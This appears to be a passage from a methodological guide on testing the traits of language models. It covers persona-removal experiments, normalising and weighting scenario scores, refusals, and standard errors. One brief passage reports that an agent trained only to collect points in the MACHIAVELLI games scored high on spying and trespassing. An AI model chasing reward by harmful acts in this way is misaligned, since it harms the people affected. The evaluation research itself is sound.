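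Several models would then answer every version without a persona, many times and in separate conversations. The researcher would divide the variation into four parts:

score = overall average + model + story + (model × story) + noise

The story term is fairly harmless. If the hotel version lowers every model's honesty by 0.20, the models' ranking stays the same as long as they all get the same stories. The model × story term, which measures how much a story's effect differs between models, is a bigger problem. Suppose model X is honest in 80% of the plumber runs and 50% of the hotel runs, while model Y is honest in 60% and 70%. Both average 65%, so giving them the same honesty score would hide what a user most needs to know, which is that X is more honest in the plumber story and Y in the hotel story.

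The researcher needs more than one decision, because the models might agree about billing errors and differ about everything else. Ten decisions, with four stories for each, 12 models and 20 runs, would require only 9,600 replies, so the cost of running the models is unlikely to be the obstacle. Writing 40 stories that really match would probably take more work.

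## The same character with and without its persona

The honesty test above has no persona, but a story about Nadia needs her as a character. Suppose the prompt says she is proud and has never owed anyone a cent, and the model has her ring the plumber about his mistake. The description may have produced her honesty, or the model might have had her ring him anyway. To find out, a researcher can repeat the decision without the description. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for thousands of decisions in 40 stories.

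### How a story becomes a test

Half of the stories are English short stories from 2026 magazines, and half are unpublished Chinese short-drama scripts. The researchers kept only stories that none of the tested models showed signs of knowing. They cut each story off 50% to 70% of the way through and held back the author's ending for comparison.

GPT-5.6 Sol turned the first part into a story world with locations, minor characters and background events, such as a town's falling groundwater. It also wrote a persona for each main character, covering traits, values, speech habits, relationships, private knowledge and the limits of what the character can do. One main character, Sela, is a shopkeeper's daughter in a city short of water. She investigates persistently and treats other people's needs as her own responsibility.

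The tested model then plays all the main characters, each with its own persona and no script for what happens next. GPT-5.6 Sol decides who acts, works out the consequences and plays the minor characters. A replay ends when the characters resolve the central conflict or all their goals, when two rounds in a row bring no real change, or when it reaches its round limit (at most 40).

Six models replayed all 40 stories. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, went through the 240 replays and listed 3,846 decisions with consequences, such as whether to reveal a secret or forgive someone. The researchers then had the model that played the character make each decision again. They rebuilt the prompt from that moment but replaced the persona with the sentence "You are a character in this story." The character kept its name, location and memories of events, along with the story so far, but lost its traits,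 relationships and goals.

### Five steps from yielding to crossing a line

To compare the two choices, the judge model gave each action one of five labels, ordered by how forcefully the character acts. Suppose the plumber calls Nadia and demands his 180 euros plus a late fee.

| Label | Meaning | What Nadia might do |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | Gives way or drops a claim | Pays the fee, though she thinks it unfair |
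| Hold | Waits, watches or avoids acting | Lets the phone ring |
| Press | Pursues a goal by ordinary means | Asks for two more weeks |
| Oppose | Openly refuses, accuses or demands | Refuses to pay the fee |
| Cross | Uses force, threats, theft or deception, or breaks a rule | Claims that the invoice never arrived |

The judge also read the persona and the situation, without seeing the action, and chose the label that suited the character best. It could add one neighbouring label if the persona clearly supported it. These one or two labels are the persona's range, *I*. If *y* is the label of the action with the persona and *y⁰* the label without it, the two main measures are

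adherence = share of decisions where y is in I

efficacy = share of decisions where y is in I and y⁰ ≠ y

Adherence measures how often the character acts as its persona suggests. Efficacy counts only those cases in which removing the persona changed the label.

### One decision, four possible cells

In one English story, two restorers, Caspar and Nell, have finished a job in Lady Isolde Varne's manor and want to collect their pay and leave. Isolde keeps the front door shut and orders them into separate rooms. Caspar's persona values solidarity with a companion in danger, so the judge chose "oppose" as his range. In GPT-5.5's replay, Caspar refused to leave Nell. Without the persona, he walked towards the foyer as ordered while looking for exits, and the judge labelled this "press".

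The second row of the table is what happened. The other rows are made up.

| Caspar with his persona | Caspar without it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses (oppose) | Refuses (oppose) | Obeyed, but no visible effect |
| Refuses (oppose) | Goes to the foyer (press) | Obeyed and effective |
| Goes to the foyer (press) | Goes to the foyer (press) | Default overrides the persona |
| Goes to the foyer (press) | Waits in silence (hold) | Neither |

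In the first row, Caspar would be in character, and an ordinary role-play test would give the model full marks, but he would have refused even without the persona. If eight of ten decisions fall in the persona's range and six of those eight have the same label without the persona, adherence is 0.80 and efficacy is only 0.20.

### What the six models did

Zhang and colleagues calculated these measures for 2,824 of the 3,846 decisions. They left out characters who failed interviews about their own personas.

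| Model | Adherence | Efficacy | Default within the persona's range | Persona prevails when default is outside | Average rise in strength with persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 74% | 65% | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 73% | 59% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.83 | 0.07 | 81% | 36% | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.86 | 0.18 | 74% | 68% | 0.14 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 72% | 54% | 0.14 |
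| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.84 | 0.16 | 74% | 60% | 0.23 |

In about three out of four decisions, the default already fell within the persona's range. The persona demonstrably changed the label in fewer than one in five decisions.

The first figure is less surprising than it sounds, because "press" was the best label for the persona in 53% of decisions. A program that always pressed would be in range more than half the time. Two actions with the same label can also differ. Caspar could press by asking for his money or by looking for another door, and a persona that changed one into the other would count as having no effect.

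Other studies also find that a persona may add little. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a sceptical character and a warm one built on the same model gave much the same main recommendations, and the sceptical one mostly added contingency plans. In *Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026), a model judged images of urban scenes. Five runs without a persona agreed with human ratings at least as well as the combined answers of about 1,200 personas.

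Gemini 3.7 Flash is the only model that clearly stands out in the table. Its default was in range more often than any other model's, and when it wasn't, the persona prevailed only about a third of the time. The other five models had efficacies of 0.16 to 0.18, which are too close to rank.

GPT-5.5 also differed when a persona supported crossing a line. Its characters did so in 64% of cases, compared with 79% to 87% for the other models. The 64% is probably based on only about 50 decisions. Each replay also took its own course, so the models faced different decisions. For a fair comparison, every model would have to continue from the same moments.

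### How cautious is the default?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's default is more cautious than its persona where the two diverge. The default was weaker than the persona suggested in about one decision in six and stronger in about one in ten, so it was usually more cautious but was bolder in well over a third of the disagreements.

Part of this tilt comes from the scale and the choice of characters. Because "cross" is the strongest option on the scale and "yield" the weakest, a default can miss either one in only one direction. These personas come from stories full of conflict and suited "cross" about four times as often as "yield", so a set of meek characters might make the same models look bold. Without the decisions where the persona suited "cross" or "yield", the split would be much more even, at roughly 11% of all decisions against 8%.

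The last column of the table gives more direct evidence because it compares the two actions with each other. Adding the persona made the average action stronger in all six models, though for Gemini the difference could be due to chance. But even the largest rise, 0.23, is less than a quarter of a step.

The endings seem to show a much stronger effect. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories settle their central conflict. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. She accepts it in the original, but neither accepts nor refuses it in any of the six replays.

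The test may have encouraged such endings. The prompt tells every character that caution, waiting and de-escalation are acceptable and that it should never add drama for its own sake. This instruction remains when the persona is removed, so it could make the default look more cautious. Also, 102 replays ended because they ran out of rounds or time, and an author, unlike a character, has reasons to finish the story.

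*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that a model's default behaviour limits the characters it plays. Models played 800 characters from books, and a judge model deducted points for behaviour that didn't fit. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for good but flawed characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The biggest drop was between flawed characters and egoists, who are selfish but not outright malicious. Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which is plausible, but they did not run the scenes without personas, and villains may simply be harder to write.

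### Knowing a character and acting like one

The researchers interviewed each character at five points in its replay about what it knew, how it felt about others and what it would do. The interviews took place in separate copies of the conversation, so they couldn't affect the story. A judge model deducted points for answers that contradicted the persona. Average scores were between 87 and 96 out of 100 and stayed steady, so the models were still following their personas.

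Lady Isolde's persona places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. In Claude Sonnet 5's replay, she affirmed this at every interview and scored 100 for her traits. Yet when the persona suggested a forceful act at one point, she changed course and acted more cautiously. The model did the same without the persona, so this decision belongs in the third row of Caspar's table.

Across 546 combinations of character and model, higher interview scores for traits were not associated with larger effects on choices (efficacy). The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.22 to +0.09, depending on the model. In all six models, characters who failed the interviews had slightly higher efficacy than those who passed. This resembles Han and colleagues' finding that personas changed self-ratings far more than behaviour.

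But the correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Most interview scores were close to the maximum, and each character had only six or seven decisions on average, so its efficacy depends largely on chance. Efficacy also depends on how unusual the character is. A model could portray a kind, sensible character perfectly and still get an efficacy of 0, because it would have made the same choices without the persona. A better test would use only decisions where the default is out of range and measure whether characters with higher interview scores follow their personas more often.

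### What remains when the persona is gone

Removing a persona leaves the model's usual assistant, which has traits of its own. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, recorded the internal activity of three open models while they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and while they answered normally. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual assistant. Normal answers lay near one end of this range, close to traits such as calm and methodical. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, suggest that the assistant is itself something like a character, which training selects from the many that a model can play. They are unsure how complete this account is. If it is right, ANIMASK compares two characters, Caspar and an assistant in Caspar's place.

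By round 13, that assistant's prompt also contains 12 rounds of what Caspar said and did with his persona, from which the model can infer a good deal about him. In the most extreme decisions, when a persona supported crossing a line, the models crossed it 80% of the time with the persona and 66% of the time without it. An assistant that lied or made threats this often in ordinary use would be alarming, but the story so far must explain much of this behavior, just as the setting alone changed how models investigated in *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026).

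Because of this inheritance, Zhang and colleagues treat efficacy as a lower bound on the persona's effect and adherence as an upper bound. For GPT-5.5, the persona could therefore have changed between 17% and 86% of the decisions. "Fewer than one in five" is the share of decisions that the study has evidence the persona changed, and the true share may be much larger.

For GPT-5.5, the researchers also replayed all 40 stories without personas from the start, so no persona could shape the earlier rounds. These replays left the central conflict 0.57 points further from a solution on a seven-point scale, about a quarter of their total distance from the authors' versions. Plot intensity changed by a similar amount, but the mood and the warmth of relationships didn't change measurably.

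The researchers ran each decision only once with the persona and once without it, so some labels will differ by chance, which also weakens the lower bound. The published shares imply that in roughly 5–8% of decisions, the default action was in the persona's range but the action with the persona was not. Many of these cases are probably due to chance, and for Gemini they are almost as common as the cases that count as effective. Repeating each decision several times with the persona would show how often the label changes by chance alone.

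The labels also depend on a judge model. The judge agreed with human annotators at least as well as they agreed with each other, but on a sample with many disagreements, the human labels gave an efficacy of 0.18 and the judge's labels gave 0.25. Caspar's default action shows how debatable a label can be. Walking to the foyer as ordered looks a lot like complying under pressure, which counts as yielding under the judge's own rules.

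Finally, actions differ in more than strength. Whether Nadia lies about the invoice or threatens to smash the plumber's van, her action counts as "cross", although only the lie is directly about honesty. If she holds, she may be patient or afraid. Yi and colleagues found that models often replaced a villain's subtle malice with crude aggression. The five-step scale gives a shouted threat and a quiet deception the same label, so a villain played this way could have perfect adherence and still be badly out of character.

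### Testing Nadia without her description

Researchers who use named characters in a trait test should run each scenario without the persona before attributing a score to the model. The table gives made-up honesty rates for two models playing Nadia in the invoice scenario.

| Description of Nadia | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Proud, has never owed anyone a cent | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.40 |
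| Takes whatever she can get | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The models look equally honest when tested with only the first description. The second row shows that Y's score came mostly from that description, and this row belongs in a profile of default behaviour. The third row shows how honest each model remains when its persona encourages dishonesty. Y's low score there isn't necessarily a fault, since Y is arguably better at playing the role.

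The two versions of a character should differ only in the persona. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026) gives a careful example using simulated people who ask a chatbot for help. The researchers deleted everything about personality from seven characters and used a program to check that all biographical details, such as age, job and household, stayed identical. Four models played each character in both versions, for a total of 56 conversations. Deleting the personality text also cut the prompt to about a quarter of its length, so a stricter control would replace that text with irrelevant details of similar length.

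Nadia's invoice is easier to test than Caspar's refusal, because the decision comes at the start and no earlier conversation can carry her persona into the second version. It is harder to decide what counts as persona. The second version should clearly omit "proud" and keep the invoice, but "has never owed anyone a cent" is a fact about her past that also suggests she is honest. Zhang and colleagues tried only one boundary between facts and traits. Nadia's scenario is short enough that a researcher can run the version without a persona both with and without the sentence about debt, which takes another 20 runs.

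## How scenario scores are averaged and normalised

A scenario test produces thousands of lettered choices, sums of money and ratings from a judge. The arithmetic that turns these into one number per trait is short, but it can affect which of two models looks more altruistic.

Statisticians face the same problem when they combine schooling, patents and internet access into an index that ranks countries, and so do AI researchers when they combine mathematics and reasoning tests into a leaderboard. Most of the published advice comes from these two fields. It applies fairly well to trait profiles, except that a high score for a trait such as risk tolerance indicates more of that trait, not better performance as it would on a leaderboard.

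### From runs to a trait score

Before scores are combined, a higher number must always mean more of the trait. If a model is asked how much it would pay to insure a bicycle, a high payment indicates low risk tolerance, so the researcher has to reverse the score. On a scale from L to U, the reversed score is L + U − x, which turns a 2 on a 1 to 5 scale into a 4. *Evaluating Personality Traits of Large Language Models Through Scenario-Based Interpretive Benchmarking*, the test with dreams, subtracts the ratings of bad traits from 10 although its scale starts at 1. The lowest possible anxiety therefore scores 9, while the highest possible creativity scores 10. Every model loses the same five points over the five reversed traits, so the ranking does not change.

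A scenario coded backwards does more damage. If a model is honest in 90% of runs in each of ten scenarios, coding one scenario backwards lowers its average from 0.90 to 0.82. The same mistake lowers the average of a model that is honest in 60% of runs only from 0.60 to 0.58. The two models therefore look more alike than they are.

The researcher then averages in two steps:

scenario score = sum of the run scores / number of runs

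trait score = sum of the normalised scenario scores / number of scenarios

Averaging the runs within each scenario first gives every scenario the same weight, however many times it was run. Suppose a model is honest in 90 of 100 runs of Nadia's invoice and in 6 of 20 runs of the dented rental car. The average of the two scenario scores is (0.90 + 0.30)/2, or 0.60, but pooling all the runs gives 96/120, or 0.80. Pooling gives the invoice five times the weight of the car, perhaps only because the researcher ran it more often while fixing the prompt. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark for image models, averages within each dataset first so that a small dataset has the same weight as a large one.

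Scenarios can end up with unequal numbers of scored runs even if the researcher planned equal numbers. In STAR, Taubenfeld and colleagues had 20 replies per scenario, and the judge could classify at least ten of them in 99% of scenarios. In a pooled average, a scenario with ten classified replies would count half as much as one with 20.

The researcher normalises scores after averaging the runs within each scenario and before averaging across scenarios. If the formula is fixed, such as dividing dollars by 100, rescaling each run first would give the same result. The order matters for z-scores because they are calculated using the spread between the models' scenario scores, and single runs vary far more than those scores do.

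### How much each scenario should count

Averaging ten scenarios gives each a tenth of the weight, which is also a choice. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a standard manual for country indices, treats all weights as value judgements, including equal ones. It also describes how equal weights favour categories with more items. If six of ten honesty scenarios are about bills, two about references and two about the speaker's own mistakes, bills make up 60% of the honesty score. The researcher can instead average within each kind of situation first and then average the three results, so that bills count for a third. That is preferable unless bills are the main concern, for example in a test of an accounting assistant.

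Double counting is harder to judge. In country indices, two indicators that rise and fall together may measure the same thing twice, and the usual remedy is to drop one or reduce its weight. The OECD advises against relying on the correlation alone. In its example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88 in 2003 but might still capture different aspects of business.

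Giving correlated scenarios less weight calls for even more caution in trait tests, because scenarios for the same trait are supposed to correlate. In an honesty test, reducing the weight of every correlated scenario would penalise the ones that best measure honesty. A lower weight is well justified only if two scenarios share something besides the trait, such as the same plumber and nearly the same invoice.

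The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* suggests checking how each indicator correlates with the combined score. A correlation below −0.3 is a warning sign. In a trait test, it could mean that the researcher coded the scenario backwards or that it measures something else. The guide also recommends five to seven indicators per dimension but accepts three. Three scenarios are probably too few to measure a trait, because a single story can strongly affect what models do.

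Some scenarios bear on several traits. The dreams test uses the same opening, a post-apocalyptic world with scarce resources, for both social support and resilience. Its judge can rate the two traits separately, but when a model chooses between two letters, the same answer has to count towards both traits. Suppose that a test has ten scenarios for honesty and ten for kindness, and that five of them appear in both sets because the truth would hurt a friend. One model always tells the truth in those five, another always spares the friend, and both are perfectly honest and kind in all the others. The first gets 1.0 for honesty and 0.5 for kindness, and the second gets the reverse. Their profiles show large differences on both traits, although the models differ only in which value they put first.

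The researcher can avoid this by assigning each scenario to one trait in advance. Dilemmas that set two traits against each other are better reported separately, for instance as "chooses honesty over kindness in 80% of cases".

### Five common scales

A sum of money and a rating must be on the same scale before they can be averaged. The table gives five ways to rescale scores, where x is a model's score in one scenario.

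| Scale | Calculation | What zero means | Where researchers use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | (x − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible) | The lowest possible answer | Shares of money in the trust game, trait-positive rates |
| Observed range | (x − lowest model) / (highest model − lowest model) | The lowest-scoring model in the group | Country charts in the OECD handbook |
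| Z-score | (x − group mean) / group's standard deviation | The average of the group | The Behavioural Consistency Index, where the group is the personas in one story |
| Distance from people | x − human score | The same score as people | STAR |
| Random player at 100 | 100 × x / random player's score | No such act at all | The story games of MACHIAVELLI |

Normalising by the scale's fixed range is the simplest method. *HELM Capabilities* (Xu, Mai and Liang, 2025), a leaderboard of five tests, used it to convert a judge's 1-to-10 ratings, so that 1 became 0 and 10 became 1. A common mistake is to divide by the maximum, which on a 1-to-5 scale would give the worst possible answer a score of 0.20 instead of 0.

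This scale does not show how much of the range the models use. Even with equal weights, a test affects the ranking more when the models' scores differ widely than when they nearly tie. On the HELM leaderboard, Gemini 2.0 Flash came first of 22 models with an average of 0.679, although other models led on four of the five tests. Xu and colleagues attribute its lead mainly to a high score in mathematics.

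Normalising by the observed range gives the lowest-scoring model in the comparison 0 and the highest 1, even if their original scores are almost identical. This exaggerates small differences, and one extreme model can squeeze all the others together at the opposite end of the scale. The normalised scores also hide the group's overall level, so a model that scores 0 for honesty may still tell the truth 95% of the time.

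Z-scores depend less on the two most extreme models, but they can also turn tiny differences into large ones. In the dreams test, the eight best models all scored between 9.4 and 9.8 for resilience. Among those eight, Mistral 7B's 9.8 would be more than two standard deviations above the mean. Mistral's score varied by about 0.2 from one evaluation to the next, so much of its lead could be luck.

When a model is scored by its distance from people, zero means that it matches them, regardless of which other models are tested. For a profile, the researcher needs the signed difference instead of STAR's distributional gap. This difference doesn't show the absolute level, so a 0 may mean that the model always takes the empathic action or that it never does, depending on what the human raters chose.

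A random player takes little compute to simulate and shows how much harm comes from the games themselves. But a score of 0 may be impossible. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested an "oracle" player, which uses the correct labels to avoid harm, on ten of the games. It still scored 44 for spying and 16 for non-physical harm, perhaps because some scenes offer no harmless choice. A model that scores 80 on both is therefore 36% of the way from the random player's score of 100 to the oracle's score on spying, but only 24% on non-physical harm. Scores also have no upper limit. An agent trained only to collect points scored 130 for spying and 197 for trespassing.

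The oracle suggests a better scale, with the random player at 0 and the oracle at 1. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of scaling for ordinary benchmarks:

normalised score = (x − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

Scores outside the two references are not clipped, so they can be below 0 or above 1. The developers raised the upper reference as stronger models appeared, so their combined scores are comparable only when calculated with the same references. A trait researcher who wants to track models over several years should use the same two references throughout.

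### Three models and a newcomer

An invented example shows how much the scale can matter. Models X, Y and Z take part in two altruism scenarios. In one, each has $100 and decides how much to give away. In the other, each writes a reply to a neighbour who needs help, and a judge rates the reply's altruism from 1 to 5. A fourth model, W, joins later.

| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | $60 | $40 | $20 | $100 |
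| Rating | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Fixed range, average | 0.675 | 0.588 | 0.500 | 0.888 |
| Observed range, without W | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| Observed range, with W | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Z-scores, without W | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Z-scores, with W | −0.62 | −0.25 | 0.12 | 0.76 |

On the fixed range, X's gift becomes 0.60 and its rating becomes (4.0 − 1)/4 = 0.75, so its average is 0.675. X leads because the gifts differ by up to 0.40 and the ratings by only 0.05.

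Z-scores remove this imbalance but create another. Before W is added, the gifts have a mean of $40 and a standard deviation of $16.33, so X is 1.22 standard deviations above the mean and Z is 1.22 below it. The ratings have a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 0.082, which puts X 1.22 below and Z 1.22 above. All three models therefore average exactly 0. A difference of 0.2 rating points, which might disappear if the judge rated the same responses the next day, counts as much as a $40 difference in gifts.

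When W gives $100, the standard deviation of the gifts rises to $29.58. W's rating is average, so the standard deviation of the ratings falls slightly, to 0.071. A $40 difference now counts the same as only about 0.1 rating points, and Z moves ahead of X although neither has changed its behaviour. Normalising by the observed range reverses their order in the same way.

This would be a serious flaw in a published profile. *Encoder vs Decoder* (2024), a comparison of language models in several languages, explicitly requires that a new model should barely affect the scores of the others. Its scoring method doesn't fully meet this requirement because it also divides by the standard deviation across models, but the effect shrinks as the number of models grows. With 50 models, W would have had little effect on the other scores. The researcher can also calculate the mean and standard deviation once,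 from a fixed group of models, and apply them to every later model.

However, the fixed range treats $40 as equal to 1.6 rating points, and the definition of altruism doesn't require this. If the judge hardly ever gives less than 3, then 1.6 points is most of the range it uses. Human data provide a more principled way to put gifts and ratings on the same scale. Suppose that people give $30 on average with a standard deviation of $20, and that the judge rates their replies at 3.7 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5. Measured in human standard deviations, X's gift is 1.5 above the human average and its rating is 0.6 above, which gives X an average score of 1.05. Y scores 0.65 and Z scores 0.25. X again ranks first, and adding W doesn't change these scores. All three scores are above zero, which means the models are more altruistic than the human average across these two scenarios, a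 comparison that neither the fixed range nor the group-based scales provide.

### Combining ranks instead of scores

Researchers can avoid deciding how many points in one scenario equal a point in another by using only the order of the models in each scenario. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calls such methods *ordinal* and those that use the size of the differences between scores *cardinal*. Ordinal methods resemble elections, with the models as candidates and the scenarios as voters.

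A simple method is to use the mean win rate, which is the share of other models that a model beats, averaged over scenarios. Xu and colleagues used it on earlier leaderboards but dropped it because it depends on which models are included and because tiny differences in score can reverse the ranks. Both problems appear in the example. All three models have a mean win rate of 0.50 without W, but adding W lowers X's to 0.33 and leaves Z's at 0.50.

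Another method is to rank one model above another if it wins in most scenarios. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) points out that this can produce a cycle. If three models rank X, Y, Z in one scenario, Y, Z, X in another and Z, X, Y in a third, then X beats Y twice, Y beats Z twice and Z beats X twice, so no model comes first. *What are the best systems?* (2022) recommends a Kemeny consensus, which is the overall ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results from the scenarios, but this can't break a perfectly symmetrical tie like the one above.

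*ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) uses the Plackett–Luce model, which gives every model a strength w and assumes that X ranks above Y with probability

w_X / (w_X + w_Y)

The assumed chance that model X ranks above model Y doesn't depend on which other models are included, because they don't appear in the formula. The method also works when each model has completed only some of the scenarios.

These methods suit a leaderboard, which mainly shows which model is best, but they are a poor basis for a trait profile because they discard the level of the trait. If X, Y and Z had given $3, $2 and $1, the ranks would be the same, and a reader would not learn that all three were stingy.

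### Refusals and missing answers

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 honesty scenarios, 48 of them honestly, and refuses the other 40. Its honesty score is 48/60, or 80%, if the researcher leaves out the refusals, and 48/100, or 48%, if the researcher counts them as failures. If the model had answered the other 40 honestly, it would have scored 88%.

The model answers 60% of the time, and 80% of its answers are honest, so a user gets an honest answer 48% of the time. The 48% is a poor trait score because it mixes honesty with willingness to answer, although a company choosing a chatbot may well care about it. The clearest solution is to publish the 80% and the 60% separately.

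Even then, the 80% is comparable with another model's score only if the refusals are unrelated to honesty. The OECD handbook distinguishes values that are missing at random from values that are missing because of what they would have been, as when people with high incomes decline to state them. No statistical test can detect the second kind. Refusals by language models are probably of this kind, since a model is more likely to decline a request when answering it would require a lie.

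Comparing models only on the scenarios that both answered helps correct for refusals. Suppose a second model answers all 100 scenarios and is honest in 70. It seems less honest than the first model, which scored 80%, but on the 60 scenarios that both answered, it is honest in 54, or 90%. The 40 difficult scenarios that the first model refused lowered the second model's average.

Filling the gaps with the model's average would leave the score at 80% but make it appear to come from 100 answers. The OECD quotes the statisticians Dempster and Rubin, who called this practice "both seductive and dangerous". Setting a minimum amount of valid data is safer. The European Commission suggests having data for at least 65% of indicators, a threshold this model would miss. Within a scenario, a researcher might require ten valid replies out of 20, which nearly all of STAR's scenarios had.

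Some answers are missing because of errors outside the tested model. Xu and colleagues found that a judge model sometimes returned its verdict in the wrong format and that the leaderboard then often counted a correct answer as wrong. They averaged the verdicts of three judges, partly so that one failure would not leave an answer without a score. In a trait test, the researcher should record a failed judgement separately from a refusal and run the judge again.

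### What a trait average conceals

A model that is always honest in half of the scenarios and never honest in the rest averages 0.50, and so does a model that is honest in half of its runs in every scenario. Someone who knows the first model's pattern can predict whether it will be honest in a given scenario, but they can't predict this for any run of the second model.

The standard deviation of the scenario scores distinguishes the two models. It is 0.50 for the first, the highest possible value on this scale, and 0 in principle for the second. With 20 runs per scenario, the second would still show a standard deviation of about 0.11 by chance, so a small spread needs no explanation. If the spread is large, the researcher should check the individual scenarios for a pattern, such as honesty about money and dishonesty about feelings.

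This spread is different from the one in the dreams test, whose tables do give a standard deviation beside every rating. That standard deviation measures variation across four evaluations of the same 15 dreams. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's score of 4.0 ± 0.0 for conflict resolution means that the judge gave the same rating four times, not that the model handles all conflicts equally well.

Using a different kind of average can also expose uneven results. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) compares the ordinary mean with the geometric mean (for two scores, the square root of their product) and the harmonic mean, both of which give low scores more influence. For scenario scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.50, the geometric 0.30 and the harmonic 0.18. The OECD recommends the geometric mean if a good result in one area should not fully make up for a bad one in another.

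That makes sense for countries but not for traits, where a low score isn't a failure. The same model's dishonesty scores are 0.1 and 0.9, which also have a geometric mean of 0.30. The model would then score 0.30 for both honesty and dishonesty, and readers' impression of it would depend on which name the researcher chose for the trait. With the ordinary mean, the two scores always add up to 1.

### Drawing the profile

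Researchers often present profiles as radar charts, in which each trait has an axis from a common centre and a line joins the model's scores into a polygon. Readers judge a polygon by its area, which is misleading. Doubling every score quadruples the area. The area also depends on the order of the axes. For a model with three traits at 1.0 and three at 0.2, placing the high-scoring traits next to each other gives a polygon more than twice as large as alternating high and low ones.

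The scale can make this worse. In the OECD handbook's example of a radar chart, the best country on each indicator gets 100 and the worst gets 0. If a researcher scaled X, Y and Z this way, X's rating of 4.0 would be at the centre and Z's 4.2 at the edge. A large polygon also looks like a good result, but a higher score on a trait such as risk tolerance is not necessarily better.

A dot plot avoids these problems. Each trait has a row, each model has a dot on a scale from 0 to 1, and a thin bar shows the spread over scenarios. The handbook has a similar chart showing one country's position within the range of all countries. For two or three models, a plain table is often enough.

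A single total for traits such as honesty, risk tolerance and trust is best left out, because it wouldn't measure anything. In the handbook's example, Finland scores 74 on a technology index, with 19 for patents and 100 for three other indicators. An average at least has a purpose there, because all the indicators are supposed to measure technological achievement.

### A recommended procedure

For most trait tests, the following steps should work:

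1. Before running the test, assign each scenario to one trait and write down its direction, its possible range and the treatment of refusals. Later choices are too easy to adjust, even unintentionally, until a favoured model wins.
2. Average the valid runs within each scenario, so that extra runs don't give a scenario extra weight. Leave out a scenario for a model with fewer than half of its runs valid, and compare two models only on scenarios that both completed.
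3. Rescale with the fixed range of the instrument, because new models can't change it. If human answers to the same scenarios exist, also give the signed difference from people. For measures without a natural maximum, such as the risk parameter from the foraging task, use people or a fixed group of models as the reference.
4. Average the scenarios within each kind of situation and then average the kinds. Equal weights are easy to explain and hard to manipulate.
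5. Beside each trait score, report the standard deviation over scenarios and the share of valid answers. The uncertainty of the score itself, its standard error, is a separate figure.
6. Repeat the calculation with z-scores, with other reasonable weights and with each scenario left out in turn. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs across Benchmarks, Reasoning Modes* (2026), which ranks models by how much energy they use on seven benchmarks, includes such a check. Two ways of averaging gave rankings that correlated at 0.985 or higher, and leaving out any one benchmark changed just as little. The ranking of X, Y and Z would fail the check, because X leads on the fixed range and ties on z-scores. In that case, the researcher should report the two scenarios separately: X gives away three times as much as Z, and their ratings are almost the same.

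## How to compare profiles across models

Suppose model X scores 0.72 on honesty and model Y scores 0.62. If the researcher repeated the whole test, the gap of 0.10 would probably change, for three reasons. Both models would give somewhat different replies to the same scenarios. The researcher might write other scenarios, some easier and some harder. The models may also react differently to particular scenarios, so a set with many invoices might favour X and a set with many reference letters might favour Y.

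AI researchers often publish scores without a margin of error, although statisticians have had formulas for calculating one for decades. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, the same model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two different models.

### The standard error of a trait score

The *standard error* is the typical distance between a measured score and the score the model would get with unlimited scenarios and runs. For n scenarios with m runs each, it is

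standard error = √(σs²/n + σr²/(nm))

Here σs is the standard deviation of the model's true scores across scenarios, and σr is the standard deviation of single-run scores within a scenario.

With 20 scenarios, 30 runs of each, σs = 0.25 and σr = 0.20, the scenario term is 0.0625/20, or 0.003125, and the run term is only 0.04/600, or about 0.00007. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 0.056. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so X's honesty score is 0.72 ± 0.11.

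A researcher who treated the 600 runs as independent would calculate a standard error of √((0.0625 + 0.04)/600), or about 0.013, and report 0.72 ± 0.03. That margin would be correct for 600 different scenarios with one run each. The table shows the precision of other designs.

| Scenarios | Runs per scenario | Replies | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 300 | 6,000 | 0.056 |
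| 40 | 15 | 600 | 0.040 |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 0.026 |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | 0.019 |

Running each scenario ten times as often barely reduces the error, but spreading the same 600 replies over 100 scenarios cuts it by more than half. Runs vary more when the model chooses between two letters, where σr can reach 0.50, but even that would raise the error in the first row only to 0.060.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same result for ordinary benchmarks by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. In one example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice instead of once reduces the squared standard error by a third, and asking four times reduces it by half, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. It is therefore worth running each scenario a few times,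 but after that, adding new scenarios is a better use of effort.

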